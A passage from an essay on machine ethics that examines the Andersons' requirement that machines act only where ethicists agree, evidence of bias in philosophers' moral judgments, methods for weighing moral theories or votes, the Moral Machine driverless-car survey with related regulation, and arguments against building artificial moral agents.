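The most natural reply is that the requirement applies earlier, when people decide where to use the robot. The care home could assign human carers to patients who are likely to refuse treatment, or ask each patient in advance whether the robot may report a refusal. A clear answer would remove much of the disagreement, because ethicists who disagree about what a robot should do without permission may well agree that it should follow the patient's choice.

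Some dilemmas will still arise without warning, and the machine needs a default for them. Ethicists who disagree about the right action may agree about what a machine should do while they disagree. They might want it to choose an action that can still be reversed when a person arrives. The 2016 wording allows this, since people can find a default acceptable without thinking it best. But no default is neutral. For example, someone who defends a patient's refusal of treatment would reject a default of keeping the patient alive until someone comes. The Andersons later exempted driverless cars from their requirement.

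The requirement that machines act only where ethicists agree is itself an ethical claim, and ethicists may well disagree about it. Their disagreement would not make the requirement self-defeating, because people would adopt it to restrict what machines decide. But a machine that follows a default in a disputed case acts on a view about how to handle disputes, and ethicists may disagree about that view too.

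### Whether ethicists are experts

The requirement also assumes that agreement among ethicists is better evidence of what is right than agreement among other people. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce discuss one account that treats the moral expert as an authority on moral questions and a rival account that treats the expert as a skilled moral agent. They argue that neither covers all moral expertise. The Andersons need ethicists to be authorities, so experiments on how ethicists judge matter more here than studies of how they behave. An ethicist who breaks her promises may still judge correctly when other people should keep theirs.

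Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran the largest test of this kind, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people if nobody acts. One was Switch, in which diverting the boxcar onto a side track kills one person instead. The other was either Push, in which one stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it, or Drop, in which one uses a lever to drop a person onto the track. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

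The order of the cases should make no difference to whether they are morally alike. Yet among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when they saw Switch first, and 56% did so when they saw it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among the specialists may be due to chance, as this comparison included only 99 of them, but there is no sign that specialising reduced the effect of order.

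Another pair of scenarios tested the effect of wording. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% chose it when the same options described how many would be saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

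Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases as the others did, but were swayed just as much. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post about a later experiment, reports that other studies have confirmed the findings.

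The effect of the wording may not be a mistake, since some readers could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe option better than if exactly 200 were saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should then have had the same effect when it came second, but answers in the second scenario moved back towards an even split. They are still inclined to think that the leading authorities on such cases would not be swayed, though they found no evidence that any level of expertise prevents the effect.

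These results would be a problem for a consensus of five, because a program could learn opposite principles for a rescue robot from the same experts, depending on how someone phrased the question. If the Andersons gave five such philosophers the version about deaths, a majority would choose the gamble 93% of the time. With the version about people saved, a majority would choose the safe option 81% of the time.

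A good reply for the Andersons would be to vary the wording and order of the cases between ethicists and count only the agreement that remains. A bias caused by wording or order would then produce disagreement, and under the requirement the machine would not act. The experiments are therefore a stronger objection to learning from a single ethicist, or from a panel who all read the same text, than to the requirement itself. Varying the wording and order does not help with a bias that every ethicist shares.

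Evidence is mixed on whether these effects extend to the principles that philosophers accept. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. With one order 62% endorsed it, and with the other 46% did. In the larger study the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference. The Andersons' 2006 procedure had ethicists give way to the verdict whenever it clashed with a principle, but they should not always do so if principles are steadier than verdicts.

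### How much philosophers agree

Of the 7,685 professional philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 completed it. The table shows how they answered some of the moral questions. The remaining respondents were undecided, rejected the question or held some other view.

| Question | Most common answer | Rival answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months | permissible, 81.7% | impermissible, 13.1% |
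| Capital punishment | impermissible, 75.1% | permissible, 17.7% |
| Human genetic engineering | permissible, 64.2% | impermissible, 19.5% |
| Diverting a trolley from five people to one | divert it, 63.4% | do not, 13.3% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | do not push, 56.0% | push, 22.0% |
| Eating animals and animal products | both permissible, 48.0% | only animal products, 26.5%; neither, 18.4% |

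They disagreed even more about theory. Respondents could choose more than one, and 37% supported virtue ethics, 32% duty-based ethics and 31% consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A third favoured moral particularism, and so doubted that there are principles of the kind the Andersons want a program to find, while 55% favoured the opposite view.

These figures don't refute the Andersons' claim that ethicists often agree. The organisers chose well-known disputes, not easy cases such as whether a robot should fetch a glass of water for someone who asks. Most respondents were not specialists in ethics. People with different theories can also agree on a case, as utilitarians and followers of Ross agree that you should stop at the accident.

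The survey is more useful for setting the threshold for consensus. If 80% were enough, a machine could make decisions about abortion on its own. Hardly anyone would accept that, and many of the 82% would object too. So either the threshold has to be well above 80%, or agreement among philosophers is not enough when the public is deeply divided. The arguments from entitlement and backlash both suggest the second.

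### When the consensus is wrong

A high threshold for agreement does not help if nearly everyone is mistaken. In the mid-twentieth century, most American doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, but within a generation nearly all thought it wrong. A hospital robot that had learned from the earlier consensus would have deceived patients and still passed any test that compared its answers with the experts'.

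The Andersons can say that the requirement is a minimum. It bars machines from acting where ethicists disagree, but doesn't guarantee that ethicists are right where they agree. The phrase "at present" in the 2015 version also allows for ethicists to change their views. When they withdraw a verdict, GenEth's users can see which clause the program has to relearn.

But machines could also make a mistaken consensus last longer. Doctors changed their minds about telling patients they had cancer partly because some doctors did tell them and saw that the patients could bear it. Identical robots that all followed the consensus would never try the alternative. Someone would have to keep checking whether ethicists still agreed, and opinion can shift without anyone noticing. Among philosophers who took the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020, the largest net shift on any question was about six percentage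 points, away from diverting the trolley in the trolley problem.

In an abstract for Texas A&M University's *Bovay Engineering and Applied Ethics Workshop* in April 2025, Michael Anderson made a more ambitious proposal, to use AI to derive principles from ethical writing of many periods and cultures. These would be "not merely based on contemporary consensus" but on the most rigorous moral reasoning available. Had such a system existed in 1955, it might have found the case for telling patients the truth. But people disagree about which reasoning is the most rigorous. Consensus is still the test if ethicists have to agree on that before the machine acts, and if they don't have to, the machine may act on a conclusion that most of them reject, which the requirement of agreement was meant to prevent.

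### Weighing theories instead of waiting for agreement

Another response to disagreement is to let the machine act on its uncertainty. In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed that it should give each moral theory a probability of being correct and choose the action with the highest expected moral value. If theory i has probability pᵢ and gives action a the value Vᵢ(a), the machine maximises

p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + … + pₙVₙ(a)

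The robot at three in the morning can decide this way. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a theory that puts the patient's autonomy first, on which silence is 3 points better than an alert, and 0.4 to a theory that puts his welfare first, on which an alert is 4 points better than silence. The weighted advantage of silence is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and that of an alert is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the robot stays silent.

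The two theories have no common unit. Doubling all the numbers in the welfare theory leaves its ranking of actions unchanged, but it raises the alert's advantage to 3.2, so the robot calls the nurse. The designers have to choose how to convert one theory's numbers into the other's, and that choice alone can determine what the robot does.

Voting can keep the most credible moral theory from winning every time. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Ecoffet and Lehman that gives each theory a limited number of votes to use over a series of decisions, with more influence for theories that the designers find more credible. Less credible theories can win some decisions by saving their votes for those that matter most by their own standards. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad favour a similar idea, a moral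 parliament.

Kolker and colleagues developed another method and tried it on a dilemma from the literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, which leaves a 16% chance of surviving until the delivery. He could take insulin from his neighbour Carla's house without her permission. If he does, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. A utilitarian would tell him to steal, while someone who holds that theft is always wrong would tell him to wait.

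Their method evaluates each possible outcome in hindsight. An outcome is open to criticism if it violates a theory that an outcome of the other action would have respected, and the chosen action made such a violation more likely. The machine picks the action least likely to lead to criticism. In a simple choice between stealing at once and waiting for two hours, stealing is certain to violate the rule against theft, so its probability of criticism is 1. Waiting is open to criticism only if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. If both theories count equally, Hal should wait, although he will probably die. The calculation does not account for whether a death is worse than a theft.

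The people responsible for the system can change this by ranking the theories. If they put avoiding deaths first, Hal should steal. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice and ranking of theories to "stakeholders", such as owners, regulators and the people affected. Making the decisive choice openly is better than hiding it in a weight, but the stakeholders may disagree about the ranking just as ethicists disagree about the theft.

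Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, rejects the idea behind Bogosian's proposal, which treats disagreement as uncertainty and so assumes that one theory is correct and we don't yet know which. Yaacov thinks that several conflicting positions can be morally acceptable in the same case, so more knowledge would not remove the conflict. He also objects that earlier systems with several principles, including the Andersons' medical adviser, apply a single moral perspective to each decision. This is true of the MedEthEx clause that makes a fully autonomous refusal decisive, but it is less fair to the other clauses, which set conditions on two or three duties at once.

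Yaacov's example is a care home resident with severe cognitive impairment who resists essential treatment and puts himself and others in danger. The robot considers the case from several perspectives and settles on minimal sedation, gentle physical guidance and reassurance. That may be a humane compromise, but the robot would be sedating a man against his will because it had weighed the arguments. The consensus requirement would at least make the robot's designers ask first whether ethicists accept this, and many people would see that as a reason to prefer the requirement.

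Probabilities can also represent the public's views rather than theories. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) uses a statistical model that divides society into a few groups with distinct moral preferences. This keeps information that an average loses. If half the population rates an action 0 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5, a rating nobody gave. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose single moderate answer can conceal groups of people with incompatible values.

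These methods are most useful when a machine has to act, because they always produce an answer. For the same reason, they don't signal that a person should take over unless the designers add such a signal. They also depend on a disputed view about how to act under moral uncertainty. At the Texas A&M workshop, Pamela Robinson argued that a higher-order problem of this kind undermines attempts to be certain that an AI system is aligned.

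### Letting experts vote

Erich Riesen, who argued alongside Mark Boespflug in 2025 for anchoring AI in moral expertise, would rely on ethicists, as the Andersons do, but would not require them to agree. At the same workshop, he proposed that designers have experts, but not the public, vote on contested questions. He thinks this avoids the problems of calculating expected moral value. It does remove the need to convert one theory's values into another's, since the experts compare the actions directly.

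Riesen also says that a vote of experts, unlike a compromise among the public, does not illicitly derive an "ought" from an "is". This is hard to accept, because a vote by 70 of 100 experts for an action is as much a fact about what people think as a public poll is. The vote supports a moral conclusion only if experts' opinions are good evidence of what is right. A defender of public polling could say the same about the public's opinions, so the case for preferring experts depends on whether they judge better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results give little reason to think they do.

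A vote can also fail to produce a winner when there are more than two options. Suppose three experts rank what a care robot should do when a patient ignores a reminder:

| Expert | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | remind again | warn | notify |
| B | warn | notify | remind again |
| C | notify | remind again | warn |

Two of the three prefer another reminder to a warning, two prefer a warning to notifying, and two prefer notifying to another reminder. The majority's preferences form a circle, as do the rankings produced by the care robot's ten-clause principle. Other voting rules can break the circle, but different rules can pick different winners, so someone has to choose the rule.

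Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, object to relying on experts alone, because a selected group may overlook the variety of values in society and problems that arise only in practice. They are also wary of majority preferences, which can perpetuate existing biases, so they look for a method that combines the two.

Expert voting would do least harm as a supplement to the consensus requirement. A care robot would act on its own where nearly all ethicists agree and call a person where they don't. If nobody answered, it would follow a default that experts had chosen by vote. Before patients and their families accept the robot, the care home could tell them what the default is and how many of the experts voted against it.

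## Driverless cars: public opinion where experts disagree

For years the Andersons held that machines should not act on their own where life-and-death decisions arise. Such decisions stir strong emotions in ordinary people, and ethicists disagree about how to weigh the relevant factors. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson made an exception for driverless cars. She had changed her mind after discussions with Edmond Awad, one of the researchers who conducted a worldwide survey on how such cars should behave in fatal accidents.

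### The exception of 2021

Her argument has five steps:

1. Causing the least harm must be a central concern of any policy, and everyone agrees on this.
2. Roads with only driverless cars would see fewer deaths than roads with only human drivers, who are often distracted, tired or impaired.
3. The public resists driverless cars, partly because one of them killed someone in Arizona and partly because some deaths will remain even with better sensors.
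4. People might accept the cars if the majority in their society could decide what a car should do when someone may die.
5. So the cars should follow the majority's view, although ethicists disagree about such cases.

Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, that driverless cars would kill 500, and that five of those 500 deaths would involve a disputed choice between victims. If the cars were kept off the road until ethicists agreed about the five, 500 more people would die each year. This is a powerful reason not to wait. But because so few deaths involve a disputed choice, the rule for making that choice would have little effect on the total. The case for putting the rule to a vote therefore depends on whether a vote would persuade people to accept the cars.

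*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites an earlier survey in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives in a crash. Yet when participants rated their willingness to buy on a scale up to 100, they gave a median of 19 to a car that would sacrifice its passengers and 50 to one that protected them. They also said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives. Adopting the majority's rule could therefore delay the cars further. A vote on dilemmas also would not address what went wrong in Arizona in 2018, where no choice between victims arose and the car's software failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

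Anderson thinks the exception is consistent with the view that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, because people give the cars their rules and answer for the results. But this reasoning would apply to every machine the Andersons have built, including EthEl, whose principle also came from people. If it is enough that a rule came from people, a hospital could let a robot switch off life support under any rule its board had approved, and the consensus requirement would never exclude anything.

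So the exception still requires that people decide, but not that ethicists agree. Ethicists don't all agree that the public may choose, either. The bioethicist John Harris, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, finds it "outrageous in the extreme" to settle who dies by sampling people's preferences. If ethicists did agree that the public may choose, the exception would fit the Andersons' 2016 wording, which requires only agreement on acceptable behaviour, even if they still disagreed about whom the car should hit.

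Anderson also changed how she used the threat of a public backlash. In 2016 it was her reason for keeping machines out of contested matters, and in 2021 it was her reason for letting the public settle them. The difference is that keeping driverless cars off the road would mean a large number of deaths. That is a reasonable ground for an exception, but it could apply to other machines too. A robot that gave emergency drugs at night might also save many lives and occasionally face a disputed case.

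### Forty million decisions

Awad's survey ran on the website Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

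Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With everything else averaged out, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Visitors also favoured people who were crossing legally, had high status, were fit or were female, though less strongly. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course.

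Countries fell into three clusters: a Western one covering North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one made up of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. Letting the majority in each society decide, as Anderson suggests, could therefore give cars different instructions on either side of a border.

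The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent any country's population. The dilemmas are also simpler than real accidents, because everyone's age and fate are certain, whereas a real car would have to work with probabilities. The website's creators say in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* that engineers should not code the visitors' preferences directly into cars. They see the preferences as information for policymakers, and sometimes as a tiebreaker when experts are divided.

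### A model of every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already gone further and built a system that could choose for a car. They used 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons by 1.3 million people. For each person they estimated a weight for each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls or doctors in a group. If β is a person's list of weights, and x and z are the features of two outcomes, the chance that this person prefers x is

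Φ( β · (x − z) )

The expression in brackets is a weighted sum of the differences between the outcomes. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns this sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 becomes 0.5 and a large positive sum becomes nearly 1.

A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance. The car then picks the outcome with the highest score under the average weights. They proved that, for a model of this kind, that outcome is a winner under all the common voting rules, so there is no need to choose between them. They intend the vote as a last resort, for when the car can't avoid an accident and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

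Averaging weights differs slightly from counting votes. In an invented example, a car can spare either two jaywalkers or one person crossing legally. Sparing the jaywalkers saves one more life but one fewer law-abiding person.

| Voter | Weight of a life | Extra weight if law-abiding | Score for sparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | −3.5 |
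| Average | 1.5 | 1.67 | −0.17 |

Two of the three voters would spare the jaywalkers, but the averaged model spares the law-abiding person because C's weights are so large. Reversals like this seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models, the winner was the same in 98.2% of two-option dilemmas and 95.1% of ten-option ones.

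These figures show that averaging loses little information, but they don't show that each person's model is accurate. Each person made about 14 comparisons, too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simulation with only ten features, 30 comparisons per voter were enough to find the right winner 84% of the time. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. Random errors will cancel out, but averaging won't remove a prejudice that most voters share, as with Delphi's crowdworkers.

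Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how a minority fares under averaging. In their simplified model, everyone in the majority has the same weights and everyone in the minority has another set. If the two sets are drawn as arrows of equal length, the average arrow points between them, closer to the majority's. On randomly drawn dilemmas, the share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If 30% of people are in the minority and the arrows are at right angles, the minority wins about 26% of disputes (23° divided by 90°). If the angle between the groups is 150°, the minority wins only 13%.

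People can also misreport their preferences to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues show that if both groups do this, either no stable outcome exists or the majority wins every dispute. But averaging is gentler on this minority than a majority vote on each dilemma, where it would lose every dispute even if everyone answered honestly.

### A principle from the majority's choices

The Andersons took the plain majority vote. With Awad and the logician Beishui Liao, they set out a method that replaces ethicists' verdicts with the public's. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, describe these steps:

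1. Experts choose features that can conflict, such as how many people the car spares and whether they were crossing legally.
2. Researchers write short scenarios, or vignettes, that set the features against each other.
3. Members of the public choose an action in each vignette, and the majority's choice becomes the verdict.
4. Inductive logic programming extracts a principle from the verdicts.
5. The principle serves as a rule for machines and, put into words, as a policy for people to discuss.

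They tried this on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, for which about 1,200 people had given some 15,500 answers. Each dilemma has two pedestrians on one side and one on the other. The sides also differ in sex and in whether they are crossing legally, and the car must either stay on course or swerve. Eight dilemmas involve adults, and the other eight repeat them with children.

In the first dilemma, staying on course kills two men crossing legally, and swerving kills a woman crossing illegally. The scores mostly count the people each action spares, but jaywalkers spared and men or women killed are counted as negative numbers.

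| Action | People | Female | Adults | Law-abiding | Male | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Swerve | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Swerve minus stay | +1 | −2 | +1 | +3 | +4 | 0 |

The majority chose to swerve. In all 16 dilemmas, in fact, it spared whoever was crossing legally, even when the car had to swerve into two girls to spare one boy. From these verdicts the program learned that one action is preferable to another if its differential is

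- at least −2 on law-abiding people, −3 on females and −1 on children, *or*
- at least −2 on law-abiding people, +2 on males and −1 on children.

Awad and colleagues summarise the policy behind the votes as sparing the legal over the illegal. This describes the votes accurately but the clauses poorly, because the algorithm added conditions on sex that the verdicts didn't require. The better action is three points ahead on legality in every case, so the legality minimum alone would have separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

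The next table shows how the clauses apply to three new cases where these conditions matter, using the same scoring. Everyone is an adult, and everyone in a given row is of the same sex.

| The car can spare | Lead on legality for sparing the law-abiding person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one jaywalker or one law-abiding person | +2 | neither action is preferable |
| five jaywalking men or one law-abiding man | +6 | kill the five |
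| five jaywalking women or one law-abiding woman | +6 | neither action is preferable |

In the first row, both actions satisfy the first clause, which allows a deficit of two points on legality. A policy of sparing people who cross legally therefore gives no answer in the simplest case it should cover. In the second row, the clauses favor sparing one person over five, and adding jaywalkers to the group would strengthen the case against it, since sparing each one loses another point on legality. In the third row, sparing the one woman satisfies neither clause, because it is four points behind on females, more than the first clause allows, and lacks the lead on males that the second requires.

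Nobody voted for any of this, since the 16 dilemmas never put more than two people against one. In the Moral Machine as a whole, the preference for saving more lives was also stronger than the preference for saving the law-abiding. An ethicist could check every case in MedEthEx, but a car may meet far more combinations of people than any set of vignettes can cover.

Awad and colleagues recognise that the clauses are broader than the policy, so they try a second algorithm to state the policy. It starts from the narrowest clause and widens it only as far as the positive examples require. But the verdicts in their worked table come from a policy they invented to illustrate the method, not from the public. The resulting clause allows a deficit of three points on legality. In the first dilemma, it therefore makes both staying on course and swerving preferable, contrary to the majority's choice.

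The same algorithm gives a much better result when run on the public's 16 verdicts. The rule it learns requires a lead of at least three points on legality and allows at most one additional death. This rule matches the voters' choices and gives no answer about the five jaywalkers, a case the voters never considered. It still gives no answer when one person is at risk on each side, so somebody would have to add a vignette of that kind.

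Experts choose the features and oversee the process in this method, and in general Awad and colleagues strongly recommend involving ethicists, lawyers and policymakers. The public decides only when these experts can't reach a consensus, in what the researchers call a tiny number of circumstances. For any real use, they want a nationally representative sample of the public. This proposal is narrower than Anderson's remark in the interview that society should adopt the majority's view, and it stays closer to the consensus requirement because experts still decide wherever they agree.

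The method's weak point is that it has no procedure for choosing features. The example included sex as a feature, although the researchers say they do not defend using it to guide policy. They also suggest that the policy they found supports protecting a car's driver when pedestrians are breaking the law. The 16 dilemmas can't support this conclusion, because everyone at risk in them is a pedestrian.

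### Public attitudes as one input

Screening out bad features beforehand may not be enough, because some majority prejudices show up only in people's answers. Moral Machine didn't ask about ethnicity or nationality, but Savulescu and colleagues point to smaller studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners and some discriminated by race, class or disability. No majority would justify programming a car to act on these preferences.

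Survey answers also fall far short of the considered judgements that Rawls wanted from competent judges. Someone clicking through 13 imaginary accidents on a website may know little about the subject and give each one only a moment's thought.

Harris concludes that the Moral Machine results are useless and that policymakers should rely on moral theory. Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories disagree and also depend partly on intuitions, and that philosophers' intuitions are open to the same biases as the public's. They argue that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They add that in a democracy, public support is itself a reason for a policy, though not a decisive one.

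In their alternative, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, researchers first discard answers that depend on wording, order or mood, check that the sample represents the population, and compare what people say with what they do. Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and citizens then examine which of the remaining preferences fit the leading ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy. Unlike Rawls's method, this one doesn't try to settle which theory is right.

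Savulescu and colleagues apply it to the Moral Machine results using utilitarianism and two rival theories. On their reading, Kantians refuse to trade some people's rights for the good of others. Contractualists choose the rule they would want if they didn't know which person they would be. If a car can spare either five people or one, someone who doesn't know which of the six they will be has a 5/6 chance of surviving under a rule of sparing the five, but only a 1/2 chance if the car tosses a coin.

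| Public preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | for | for | against | strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | for | probably for, if the gap is large | against | needs more deliberation |
| Women over men | against | against | against | reject, however popular |

This approach treats the two kinds of disagreement better than a vote does. Public opinion can't overrule ethical theories where they agree, as they do about whether a person's sex should count, but it carries more weight where reasonable theories conflict. The approach would also have caught the fault in the clauses that Awad and colleagues learned, because the deliberators would have rejected the conditions on sex when they examined them.

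But the method's result depends on which theories the deliberators include and how they interpret them. Saving more lives passes because two theories support it and one opposes it, but a panel with two Kantian theories and one utilitarian theory would reject it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. Sparing people who are acting legally is probably such a preference, since they expect contractualists to care directly about who was responsible for a risk and utilitarians to care only about the consequences of taking responsibility into account.

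They are also lenient with the data. They accept the Moral Machine preferences as close to considered judgements because respondents' age, sex, education, income and views did not reverse any of them, and because people gave similar answers to pictures and to text. Those checks show that the preferences are stable, but not that respondents had thought about them, since a prejudice can also be stable.

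### What the official rules require in 2026

In 2017 a German government commission of experts published the first official ethical guidelines for driverless cars. The guidelines put human life above animal life, as the public does, but prohibit any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The ban on distinguishing by age conflicts with the public's strong preference for sparing children. Awad and colleagues warned in 2018 that policymakers who adopt such a rule must be ready to explain it when a driverless car kills a child.

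The European Union has taken the same position in binding law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and is in force; its latest version dates from March 2026. Comenius Blog's *Top priority* explains that under these rules a driving system must give human life the highest priority and, when it can't avoid a risk to life, must not discriminate by personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore could not use the clauses on males and females in the EU. It is less clear whether the regulation forbids a rule against jaywalkers, because crossing illegally is an action rather than a personal characteristic.

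A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must make a documented case that their system is safe and run a safety management system. The regulation has not yet taken effect. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft, which reached the Secretary-General on 28 July.

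A ban on distinguishing between people leaves open what a car should do when it must hit someone. The German guidelines are least clear about whether the number of victims should matter. They prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but also say that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". An engineer whose car can hit either one person or three could cite the guidelines for either choice. Experts have been unable to settle this question and the public has a clear view on it, so it is better suited to being decided by public opinion than questions about the victims' age, sex or conduct.

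## The proposal not to build moral machines at all

The Andersons would keep machines out of most disputed matters, and the method they developed with Awad would let the public settle some of them. Both proposals presuppose that some machines should reason about ethics. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons researchers had given for building such machines and found none good enough. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and about more than safety and security. They want a moratorium on selling robots whose makers claim this ability, though academics could continue to study such robots.

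In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey (2017) reviewed working systems, including MedEthEx and EthEl, and found that they work only in narrow domains. She thought it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence.

The fullest replies came within two years. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers, including the Andersons, answer each reason separately and often disagree with one another. Formosa and Ryan (2020), in *Making Moral Machines*, reject both a ban on all moral machines and the idea that every machine should be one. They want to ask which machines should reason morally, in what context and for what purpose.

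### Inevitability, trust, misuse and moral understanding

Some researchers say that moral machines are inevitable because robots will work wherever people can get hurt. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that, by this reasoning, kettles and fridges would need moral reasoning too. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason ethically. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used in life-and-death situations, but the operator makes the decision. Fabio Fossa, one of the eight respondents in Poulsen and colleagues, replies that Corti is a weak example because it isn't autonomous. He argues that if a person needs moral judgement to do a task, automating the whole task hands that judgement to the machine. He is right, but people still choose whether to automate the task. His co-author Alan Winfield agrees with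 van Wynsberghe and Robbins that moral machines are not inevitable.

The second claim is that moral reasoning would make the public trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people should trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process. They think the remedy in each case is openness, through published methods, codes of conduct or certification. The Andersons answer that their robots can cite a principle and the cases behind it, and that their method permits no inconsistency. But the method ensures consistency only in the training cases, since the driving principle contradicts itself when lane keeping conflicts with avoiding a collision. Formosa and Ryan concede that ethics can even make a machine harder to predict, because a weapon with ethical limits might not explode if it detects a child, whereas an ordinary bomb would.

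Moral machines might also refuse to take part in wrongdoing, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that designers can say what counts as misuse. In one case, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, and the breathalyser in her car stops the engine from starting. In another, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan point out that a car without moral reasoning doesn't avoid the problem, because it still won't start. In the wine case, the Andersons suggest that a doctor could tell the robot how much drinking should prompt a call to her. Erica Neely, also in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the answer depends on the robot's job. A robot that serves as a second pair of hands should fetch the wine, but one that the patient has accepted as a guardian of his health probably shouldn't. Both answers rely largely on instructions that people give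 beforehand. This supports the critics, because a robot can follow such instructions without moral reasoning.

Finally, building moral machines might teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people don't reason by ethical theories, so programming a theory reveals little about human morality. This reply doesn't address the Andersons' aim, which was to state what is implicit in ethicists' verdicts. Formosa and Ryan cite the MedEthEx principle, which the Andersons say nobody had stated before. But learning about morality is a reason to do research, which the moratorium would allow, and not to sell robots.

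### Whether a safe machine is enough

The claim that moral reasoning prevents harm is closer to the Andersons' work. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that people have always dealt with dangerous technology by adding safety features and limiting where it is used. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. They argue that researchers who want to prevent harm should build safe robots and call them "safe", because the word "moral" suggests to users that the robot cares about them.

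In one experiment, Winfield programmed a robot to keep other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. When two of these headed for the hole, the robot had no rule for choosing between them and, as Sharkey recounts, sometimes dithered. Critics said that the robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical, since a faster one might have saved both.

Formosa and Ryan agree that robots should be safe and capable, but describe three kinds of case in which that is not enough:

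- Doing nothing allows harm. A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't pull you out either.
- The safety of one person conflicts with that of another, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

Even then, they think a machine needs moral reasoning only if leaving the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

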